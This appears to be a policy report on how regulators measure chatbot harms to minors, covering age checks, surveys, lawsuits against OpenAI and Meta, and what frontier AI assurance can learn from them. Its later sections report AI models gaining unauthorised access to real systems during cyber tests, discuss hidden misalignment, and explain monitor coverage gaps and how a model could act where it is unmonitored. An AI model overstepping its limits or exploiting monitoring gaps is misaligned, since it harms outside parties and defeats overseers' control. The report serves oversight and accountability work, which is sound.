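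Measuring the miss rate on a live service is hard because the provider doesn't know its users' true ages. It could ask a random 2,000 of the users it treats as adults to show identification. In this example, about 12 of them would be minors, but minors are the most likely to ignore the request. If 200 people did not respond, the sample might contain anywhere from a few minors to more than 200. Testing the system on volunteers whose ages the provider has confirmed avoids this problem, but volunteers have less reason than ordinary teenagers to disguise their age.

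### Privacy and access

Age checks require adults as well as children to hand over personal data, and companies can lose it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users from one of its suppliers. Many of these users had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age. The Australian trial found that some age-check companies were keeping more data than they needed because they expected regulators to want it later.

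Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *The Commission’s approach to age assurance* that the EU guidelines overstate how proportionate age verification and estimation are, and neglect important data protection concerns. The European Data Protection Board was more positive about the draft guidelines, calling the Commission's recommendations "very clear and practical" (EDPB, 2025).

The best reply to the privacy objection is to separate proof of age from identity. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025) describes a prototype app, released by the Commission, that lets people prove their age to a platform without giving it their personal data. This would help a great deal with document checks, but not with age inference, in which a provider may analyse intimate conversations for signs that a user is young. 5Rights points out a related problem, recognised in the EU guidelines, that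 less accurate methods may process more personal data than accurate ones.

UK regulators expect providers to address both privacy and accuracy. In advice published by DRCF (2025), a forum for UK regulators, the ICO recommended that an unnamed business produce a DPIA justifying its age-check method and the level of certainty the method provides. Such a DPIA would be more useful than Snap's risk ratings if the provider supported that level of certainty with measured error rates.

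Age checks may also exclude adults who look young or have no passport or credit card. Ofcom suggests offering several methods. For the UK's planned social media ban for under-16s, the government says many adults will not need a new check because, for example, they may have had an account for more than 16 years or have a credit card connected to it (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Fact sheet*, 2026). Account age will not help chatbot users soon, because ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and none of its accounts will be 16 years old before late 2038.

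Minors may also lose access to help. In eSafety's survey, 20% of the children who had used a chatbot had asked one for advice about their mental health or wellbeing, and some of them might have asked nobody else. A ban removes the risk but also that help, which a version for teenagers can keep available.

### What a provider must prove when it excludes minors

A provider has to show either that its conversations with minors are safe or, if it excludes minors, as Character.AI did when it withdrew chat for Australian minors, that the exclusion works. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a provider covered by the Act may conclude that children cannot access its service only if its age assurance means they are "not normally able" to do so.

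With age checks, a regulator can measure the share of minors the check fails to identify instead of testing separately for sexual content, self-harm and emotional dependence. But each minor the check misses is still exposed to a chatbot meant for adults, and Australia's Tier 1 rules have the same weakness.

Excluding minors can still prevent harm when the age check is imperfect. If each of the 100,000 minors in the example had one conversation with a teenage version, the harm rates at the start of this section imply that 1,450 conversations would be harmful. If the provider excluded minors instead and 5,000 got through to the adult version, there would be 500 harmful conversations.

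The other 95,000 would have to go without or use something else. If a tenth of them moved to a chatbot with no protections and a harm rate of 10%, they would have 950 harmful conversations there, and the total would be 1,450 again. The provider's records would include only the other 500. To find out about the 950, a regulator would need to ask teenagers what they use instead.

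## Incident reports, surveys and internal documents

A regulator can find out what has happened to real children by counting the incidents a provider recorded, asking children directly, or reading what the provider's staff wrote to one another. The ICO drew on Snap's log of problem replies, and the FTC has demanded complaints data from seven companies. The incident counts eSafety published for four companion services show how easily such figures can mislead.

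### User reports at four companion services

eSafety asked each provider how many reports it had received, from users or anyone else, and then confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service. The counts are worldwide, cover July to September 2025 and are not limited to minors. eSafety did not check them.

| Provider | Self-harm | Pornography | Child abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 642 | 3,164 | 1,527 |
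| Chai | 28 | 504 | 8 |
| Nomi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chub AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | 47 |

The table makes Character.AI look like the most dangerous service and Nomi the safest partly because Character.AI is much bigger. About 5% of Australian children had used Character.AI, compared with 0.3% for Nomi. Dividing each service's self-harm reports by its share reduces the ratio between them from 321:1 to about 19:1. This adjustment is crude because the reports came from users of all ages around the world, not just Australian children.

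The remaining gap could mean that Character.AI's chatbots behaved worse, or that the company was better at receiving and confirming reports. Someone has to read a report before the company can confirm it, and Character.AI had 16 moderators while Nomi had no dedicated safety staff.

The providers' rules also affected the counts. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging suicide, so it had no such breaches to confirm. All 47 of its reports about child abuse material concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in spotting harmful content. Chai let users switch on adult material, which may have reduced the number of sexual replies that broke its rules.

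Users also need to know that they can report a reply. In *Talking to machines*, the full report of eSafety's survey of 1,950 children, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) found that only 32% of those who had used a chatbot knew that at least some of their chatbots had a reporting option, while 52% were unsure. Even among children who had had a potentially harmful interaction, only half knew of a reporting option. Chai told eSafety that it has since upgraded its reporting system, so its count of reports could rise even if its chatbots behave as before.

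### What would make the counts comparable

Suppose two services each have a million conversations with minors in three months:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Reported by users | 100 (10%) | 25 (0.5%) |
| Confirmed by the provider | 80 (80% of reports) | 10 (40% of reports) |

Service A has eight times as many confirmed reports as Service B but only a fifth as many harmful conversations. A regulator that compared the report counts would put pressure on the wrong company.

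To compare services fairly, the regulator would need a denominator, such as the number of conversations each service had with minors in the period, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful conversations that become confirmed reports. In the example, the detection rate is 8% for Service A and 0.2% for Service B. eSafety published neither figure for the companion services.

A provider could estimate its detection rate by having trained reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If they found 100 harmful conversations and the provider had confirmed user reports about four of them, the detection rate would be about 4%. At that rate, 642 confirmed reports would represent about 16,000 harmful conversations. Because the estimate relies on only four reported cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 6,500 to 58,000.

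Reviewers would have to read teenagers' private conversations to do this. Removing names would help, but a long conversation can still identify someone. A provider could limit the intrusion by sampling a few thousand conversations a year, and a regulator would still learn more from that sample than from an unadjusted count of complaints.

### What children told eSafety

eSafety's survey ran from 2 February to 4 March 2026, just before most of Australia's new codes took effect. One in five children who had used a chatbot said it had done something potentially inappropriate or harmful. If the survey is representative, that would be about 400,000 Australian children.

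| What a chatbot had done | Share of child users |
|---|---|
| Tried to control them in some way | 13% |
| Said hateful things about a group of people | 9% |
| Sent nude or sexual images, or chatted about kissing or sex (ages 13 to 17 only) | 7% |
| Gave harmful advice | 6% |
| Bullied or insulted them | 6% |
| Any of the above | 20% |

The most common kind of harm was controlling behaviour. About 8% of users said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% said one had suggested that only it understood them. eSafety's published counts of reports have no category for this behaviour, so a provider could have no confirmed reports of self-harm, pornography or abuse material even if its chatbot regularly pressed children to keep talking.

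In the final survey results, 4% of users said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body, up from 3% in the figures eSafety released in March. About 125,000 Australian children have used Character.AI. If 4% of them received such a suggestion there, that would be 5,000 children in one country, compared with 642 confirmed self-harm reports worldwide in three months. The comparison is loose because the survey covered any chatbot at any time in the past, and "bad for your body" could include poor diet advice. But it suggests that very few such incidents become confirmed reports.

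eSafety recruited children through their parents, so its survey includes children whom a provider's records list as adults. In the survey, 47% of users said a chatbot had made them feel something negative at least some of the time, and 15% said one had made them feel hopeless. Of those who had felt something negative, 63% had told a real person at least some of the time.

The rate differed by sexual orientation. Among teenagers who identified as gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight, or who were still working out their orientation, 31% had had a potentially harmful interaction, compared with 16% of straight teenagers. The 31% figure is imprecise because only 86 of the chatbot users were in that group. Teenagers in that group were also more likely to have used a chatbot for romance or to talk about their feelings, which may explain part of the difference.

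The survey has other limits. The children came from an online panel, not a random sample, and some may have hidden their use of companions from their parents. The researchers do not know whether teenagers had asked for the sexual content they received. The exposure figures also do not identify which company's chatbot was responsible, so eSafety could use them to choose what to investigate but would need other evidence against a particular provider.

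Surveys give some idea of how many minors use chatbots, but their results are hard to combine. Senator Markey's office cites a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. eSafety found that 8% of children aged 10 to 17 had. The two surveys probably defined a companion differently, since eSafety classified each product by how its maker marketed it. A 2026 study by O'Neil and colleagues, cited by Herbert and colleagues, found that American children who were lonely or struggled to make friends were particularly likely to discuss their feelings with AI. A survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse.

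### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI can use ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often users mention suicide, without relying on what users remember. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society puts the last group at 560,000 people.

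These figures show how many users may be in distress but do not measure how many received a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its self-harm standards by 65%, but it did not state the rate in live use. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 3% to about 1%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

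OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of rare events. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are suicidal, and a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,200 people and wrongly flag almost 10,000. If the company reported everyone flagged, its count would be about seven times the true number. A regulator therefore needs to know how the company corrected for false alarms.

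The estimates are also weekly. Over a year, the share of people showing signs of suicidal planning could range from 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

OpenAI gave no separate figures for minors. If under-18s were 5% of its 800 million weekly users and showed signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as other users, about 60,000 of them would do so each week, but both assumptions are guesses. OpenAI now predicts users' ages, so it could publish an estimate for those it treats as minors.

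### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, reports that the rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children but barred describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

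Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children, Meta removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. The company declined to provide the revised document.

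The rules undermine one possible defence, that a bad reply was a rare malfunction, though they do not show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. Four months earlier, Meta had dismissed the *Wall Street Journal*'s test conversations as "manufactured". A provider can plausibly call a reply a malfunction if it broke the rules, but this is much harder if the rules allowed it.

Senator Hawley's office (2025) responded to the leak with a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the day after the story appeared. Less than a month later, the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to hand over records about their chatbots, although it did not say that the leak was the reason.

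### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, but never stopped a conversation. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age.

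If these allegations are true, OpenAI had enough information to intervene. Even an alert threshold of 90% confidence would have produced 23 alerts about one boy. The complaint also says that a photograph of his preparations, which he sent shortly before his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk. A system that judged the image together with his earlier messages would have been much more likely to recognise the danger than one that scored the image alone.

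The numbers are less clear as evidence of what OpenAI knew. The complaint describes them as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But the family already had his conversations, and OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers. If the family's lawyers ran the messages through that tool after his death, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it had noticed. OpenAI's logs should show whether its systems recorded the scores at the time.

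The family also alleges that OpenAI weakened its safeguards before he died. Its published guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content, and according to the complaint, OpenAI removed this requirement in May 2024. The plaintiffs' *News Alert* (2025) says this changes their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Outsiders can check the wording of the guidelines, so this allegation is easier to test than the one about flagged messages. OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. A flat refusal may not be safer for a suicidal teenager, who might stop talking.

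The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI initially offered its sympathies, said it was reviewing the claim, and announced that it would improve how it blocked harmful content. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the user's death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had acknowledged on the day of the original lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It made that statement four months after he died, so the family still needs earlier evidence to show that OpenAI knew about the problem while he was using ChatGPT.

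OpenAI would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users a week who showed signs of suicidal planning, and more to deal with false alarms. It would need far fewer if it started with users it believed to be minors or those it had flagged repeatedly.

### *New Mexico v. Meta*

State attorneys general can sue companies under consumer protection law and demand internal documents once a case is under way. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of its platforms and obtained staff emails and messages about its chatbots. These documents became public on 26 January 2026, shortly before the trial.

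Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that, according to the documents, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* says that, according to the documents, he also opposed explicit conversations between chatbots and minors, but rejected parental controls. In one exchange, a Meta employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off.

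Stone said the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selected information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Selective use is a reasonable objection to any documents chosen by one side in a lawsuit. Meta could address this by publishing the rest of the discussion, particularly its leaders' stated reasons for rejecting the controls.

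The jury found in March that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. Fortune (2026) reports that jurors agreed the company had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. They imposed $375 million in penalties, the maximum $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal.

In August, in a separate phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they harmed the public as a whole. He found them "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis and ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund to help reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026). The five-year order also requires safeguards for AI chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones), but these protect only children in New Mexico (Education Week, 2026).

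*State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice's summary of the case, covers Meta's public statements, recommendation systems, age checks and addictive features, but does not mention chatbots. The verdict therefore should not be treated as a ruling on Meta's chatbots. The emails may have affected how jurors saw the company, but nothing published shows that the verdict depended on them.

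### The states' claims against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They particularly emphasize what OpenAI told parents, and cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

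The states rely partly on whistleblowers and others who monitored safety inside OpenAI to show that the company should have known about the dangers. The states have yet to prove these claims. If the cases continue, the states can seek the same kinds of emails that New Mexico obtained from Meta, and nine state courts could consider much the same evidence.

Families are suing separately. Tech Justice Law (2026), a US advocacy organisation, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Such cases may reveal complete conversations, which show how a chatbot behaved with one child over weeks or months, but not how many other children had similar conversations.

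### Why knowledge can matter more than frequency

Some laws make a company's knowledge part of the offence. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act applies to misleading statements that a business makes knowingly, and the state can collect civil penalties only for wilful violations. An email in which safety staff warn an executive about a risk is direct evidence of knowledge, while an estimate that 0.02% of replies were sexual is direct evidence only if somebody at the company had seen it.

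In a negligence case, a warning helps show that the company could have foreseen the harm. California courts can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. It therefore matters whether OpenAI's systems flagged the messages while Adam Raine was alive or his family's lawyers generated the scores later.

A company can also dispute a harm rate more easily than a documented decision. It can argue about the sample, the definition of harm or the number of conversations, as Meta did when it compared journalists' tests with its total replies. But a single record can prove that an executive read a warning and rejected the proposed safeguard.

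Such records also affect how far a regulator can trust the provider's other evidence. eSafety and the ICO relied heavily on what providers told them. If a provider's emails show that it privately rated a risk as serious while assuring parents it was small, a regulator has good reason to ask for proof of the provider's other claims.

Evidence of what a company knew has the same weakness as the FTC's demand for records, because a company that never looked for a problem has little to hand over. Meta employed people to raise concerns, and their messages became evidence against it. Negligence law reduces this problem by also covering risks a reasonable company should have discovered.

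Internal documents are a poor guide to the scale of harm. An email might describe a fault without showing whether it affected ten children or ten million. A regulator deciding which risk to tackle first still needs to know how common each harm is, even if a court can find a company liable without that information.

### Laws that require regular incident reports

Lawsuits and leaks produce evidence irregularly, often only after someone has been hurt, while a reporting duty can produce it every year. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they find it. eSafety notes that the clearing house received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, an increase of 1,325% from the year before. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or more companies reporting. The duty covers only material that a company finds, so a provider that never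 checks its chatbot's replies has less to report.

The New Mexico order requires Meta to file public compliance reports with the court twice a year. Each report gives the state a chance to ask whether the chatbot safeguards are in place, although they could be in place and still fail often.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

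The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the operator has improved its detection, or because the service has grown. An operator that fails to detect any users in distress would report zero. The law does not require a separate count for minors, or any count of harmful replies.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If SB 243 had applied, OpenAI would have had to include in its annual count any of those replies that qualified as crisis referrals, but it would not have had to report any figures on the replies his parents say encouraged him. California could make the reports much more useful by also asking for the number of users under 18 and the failure rate in a random sample of their conversations, including those the operator's systems had not flagged.

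## What frontier AI assurance can take from these cases

A regulator investigating whether a chatbot harms teenagers can start with harm that has already happened, but with the most capable AI systems, people worry most about unprecedented events, such as a model secretly working against its developers. Frontier assurance aims to give outsiders justified confidence in safety claims about these systems. So far it depends mainly on reports companies write about themselves and on evaluators the companies choose to let in.

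### Risk reports and outside evaluators

Anthropic published a trial risk report on its own models in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the models' own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The evaluator METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic issued further reports in February and August 2026.

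The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case, the developer splits its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can point to the step that fails. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, where a model has aims its developers did not intend. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and has gone unnoticed.

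Anthropic supports this claim with four others, each weaker than the conclusion. It calls hidden misalignment "unlikely" in light of its earlier models and its alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" in light of its training experiments and the way it trained these particular models. Weak evidence can add up. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at even and each piece of evidence divides those odds by three. If the pieces are independent, the probability falls to about 1%. But if all four share a flaw, such as relying on tests that a clever model can fool, they may be worth little more than one piece, and the probability stays near 25%.

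Outside evaluators usually work with what the company gives them. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and 10 business days of access to the model. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit the summary before METR approved it. Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them before and after release, according to a UK government factsheet. The US signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

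Since 15 October 2026, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as its own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but its reviews have been critical enough to suggest that it does not simply approve what it reads. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the legal power that the ICO used to get Snap's risk assessment when Snap would not hand it over.

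### METR's review of the August report

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was very low, and ai.rud.is (2026) attributes the change to incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

On 20 October, METR's reviewers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

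The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

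Anthropic publicly admitted gaps in its monitoring of AI agents but described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and the data used to train future models. METR read the withheld examples and concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

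Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact their text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

METR has twice reviewed another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk that AI takes over research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found the evidence in the February report inadequate, so it relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In November, METR had much more evidence when it reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

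| Review in 2026 | What METR could see | Risk METR agreed with | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Report and some non-public material | Very low | Report's evidence did not support its conclusion |
| October, misalignment | Internal report only | Low | Methods might miss a higher risk |
| November, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Low | Models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

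The ICO accepted Snap's reasoning but declined to endorse its conclusions. METR, by contrast, has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while finding fault with the reasoning. A company could quote either verdict as approval, so an evaluator needs to say separately whether it thinks the risk is low and whether the company has shown that it is.

Better access has not made the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to list important evidence it could not discuss.

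*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much the public can miss. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was compatible with Anthropic's estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

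### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The US vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

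The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

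The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. If each company writes its own standards, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its rules without finding out whether the rules are any good. The safety pledges that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 had a similar gap. Some called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller noted that they did not specify who would do the auditing.

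More detail may come from the government's AI task force, which has commissioned a report covering "model control and accountability". Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the task force had 120 days to finish, which should take it to around mid-February, after both of the companies' deadlines. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whose agency, the FTC, ordered Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company to hand over records about chatbots and minors. These companies must answer the FTC about teenagers' conversations, but they promised voluntarily to let auditors examine the risk of a catastrophe.

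### Reasons for ratings and rejected safeguards

Chatbot regulators have tried several practices that could make audits of frontier AI models more useful. This is an inference from the regulators' cases, not something they recommended.

The simplest lesson is to require reasons for every risk rating. The ICO dismissed Snap's one-word ratings and accepted a version with explanations. Anthropic already gives reasons at length, so frontier evaluators could also ask for the underlying data and a statement of what would change the rating. METR's May review shows why the data matter. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its model, and its summary of the results counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reviewer who had only the company's explanation might have missed this error. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.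 Stating in advance what would raise a rating from low to moderate would also make it harder for a company to explain away bad results.

Snap also had to explain which safeguards it had considered and rejected, and the FTC asked seven companies the same question. In frontier assurance, the obvious place to ask it is about monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, only about half of the text that Anthropic's AI agents process passes through one of its main monitors. An evaluator could ask why the rest does not, what covering it would cost, and who decided against it. The company could not publish its full answer, because an attacker, or a future model trained on that answer, could learn from it what is not monitored. An evaluator would need to read the internal discussion and publish a judgement on whether the reasons were good.

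### Whether the safeguard is really there

The ICO compared the warning described in Snap's risk assessment with the one in the app. An official with a phone could check many chatbot safeguards the same way, but nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company is monitoring an agent on its own computers.

In something close to an inspection, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. ai.rud.is says there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off, so confirming that it exists would be too weak a test. An inspector would need to check without notice, on several days, that it was running on the agents with the most access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report discloses an instance of unmonitored agents with access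 to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but every such case that goes unreported weakens a safety argument that depends on monitoring.

### Compulsory questions and signed answers

eSafety made four companion providers answer the same questions, so that readers could compare them. METR has already used common questions on a voluntary basis. In 2025 it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading.

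A compulsory version would need an authority that could fine companies for answering falsely or not answering. It would also need shared definitions, because "monitored" could mean that software scans every action as it happens or that someone reads a sample the following week. It might be enough to start by asking each company what share of its internal AI agents' activity it monitors and what share of harmful actions planted as a test the monitor catches. Answers from six companies would show whether any was far behind the others, even if the answers stayed confidential.

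The outcome of Snap's case depended partly on an executive's signed witness statement, which the ICO believed even though four earlier documents contradicted it. Signed statements seem best suited to facts that a named person can check, such as which models a report covers, whether the monitors were on, and whether the company has left out any known incident. A signed statement that a model has no hidden aims would not be useful. There also needs to be a penalty for signing a false statement, which the accord does not provide.

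Company statements about frontier incidents can turn out badly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's list that includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. A signature would not have settled what the models' behaviour meant, but it might have made someone separate the facts from the interpretation before sending the letter.

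### Error rates for each safeguard

eSafety asked companion providers for error rates and received almost nothing that outsiders could use. Frontier companies need to answer a better version of the question, because their arguments often depend on several safeguards working together.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks. If it checks only half of the agents' actions, and harmful actions are equally common in both halves, it catches 45% of them overall. If a model could identify the unmonitored half and take its harmful actions there, the overall rate could fall towards zero. If a company reported only the 90% figure, its report would be accurate but very misleading.

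UK AISI has done this for its own monitor, which looks for models that cheat in tests. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand to estimate how much it missed, and reported its results as a lower limit on the amount of cheating. A company could do the same for each safeguard if it had enough examples, ideally written by outsiders and kept out of the safeguard's training data. But people can collect only the kinds of misbehaviour they have already recognised, so a miss rate of 5% on known tricks is weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss a new one.

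### Unannounced outside tests

The Garante and campaign groups tested chatbots through the same sign-up pages that children use, without asking the providers to prepare. Frontier evaluators can also open ordinary accounts, but Anthropic argues that its customers' use of a model is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside the company. An unannounced test would have to take place inside the company, perhaps run by evaluators who already have the sort of access METR's six staff now have. The company would need to agree in advance to let them test any model, including unreleased ones, on any day.

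Such tests can do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off, the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. An adult who tests a chatbot by posing as a 14-year-old may get an upsetting reply, but is unlikely to harm anyone outside the test. Frontier testers need sealed networks and someone ready to stop the test, and these precautions make it harder to hide from the model that it is being tested.

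### Incident records

The ICO learned a lot from Snap's daily log of problem replies, and California will require companion chatbot operators to file annual figures on crisis referrals. Anthropic's search of its own records provides the best argument for placing similar duties on frontier companies.

In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

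This is somewhat reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search, because a method that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The incident rate also depends on which records are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure makes the problem look about 2,500 times rarer, largely because it includes many records of much less dangerous work.

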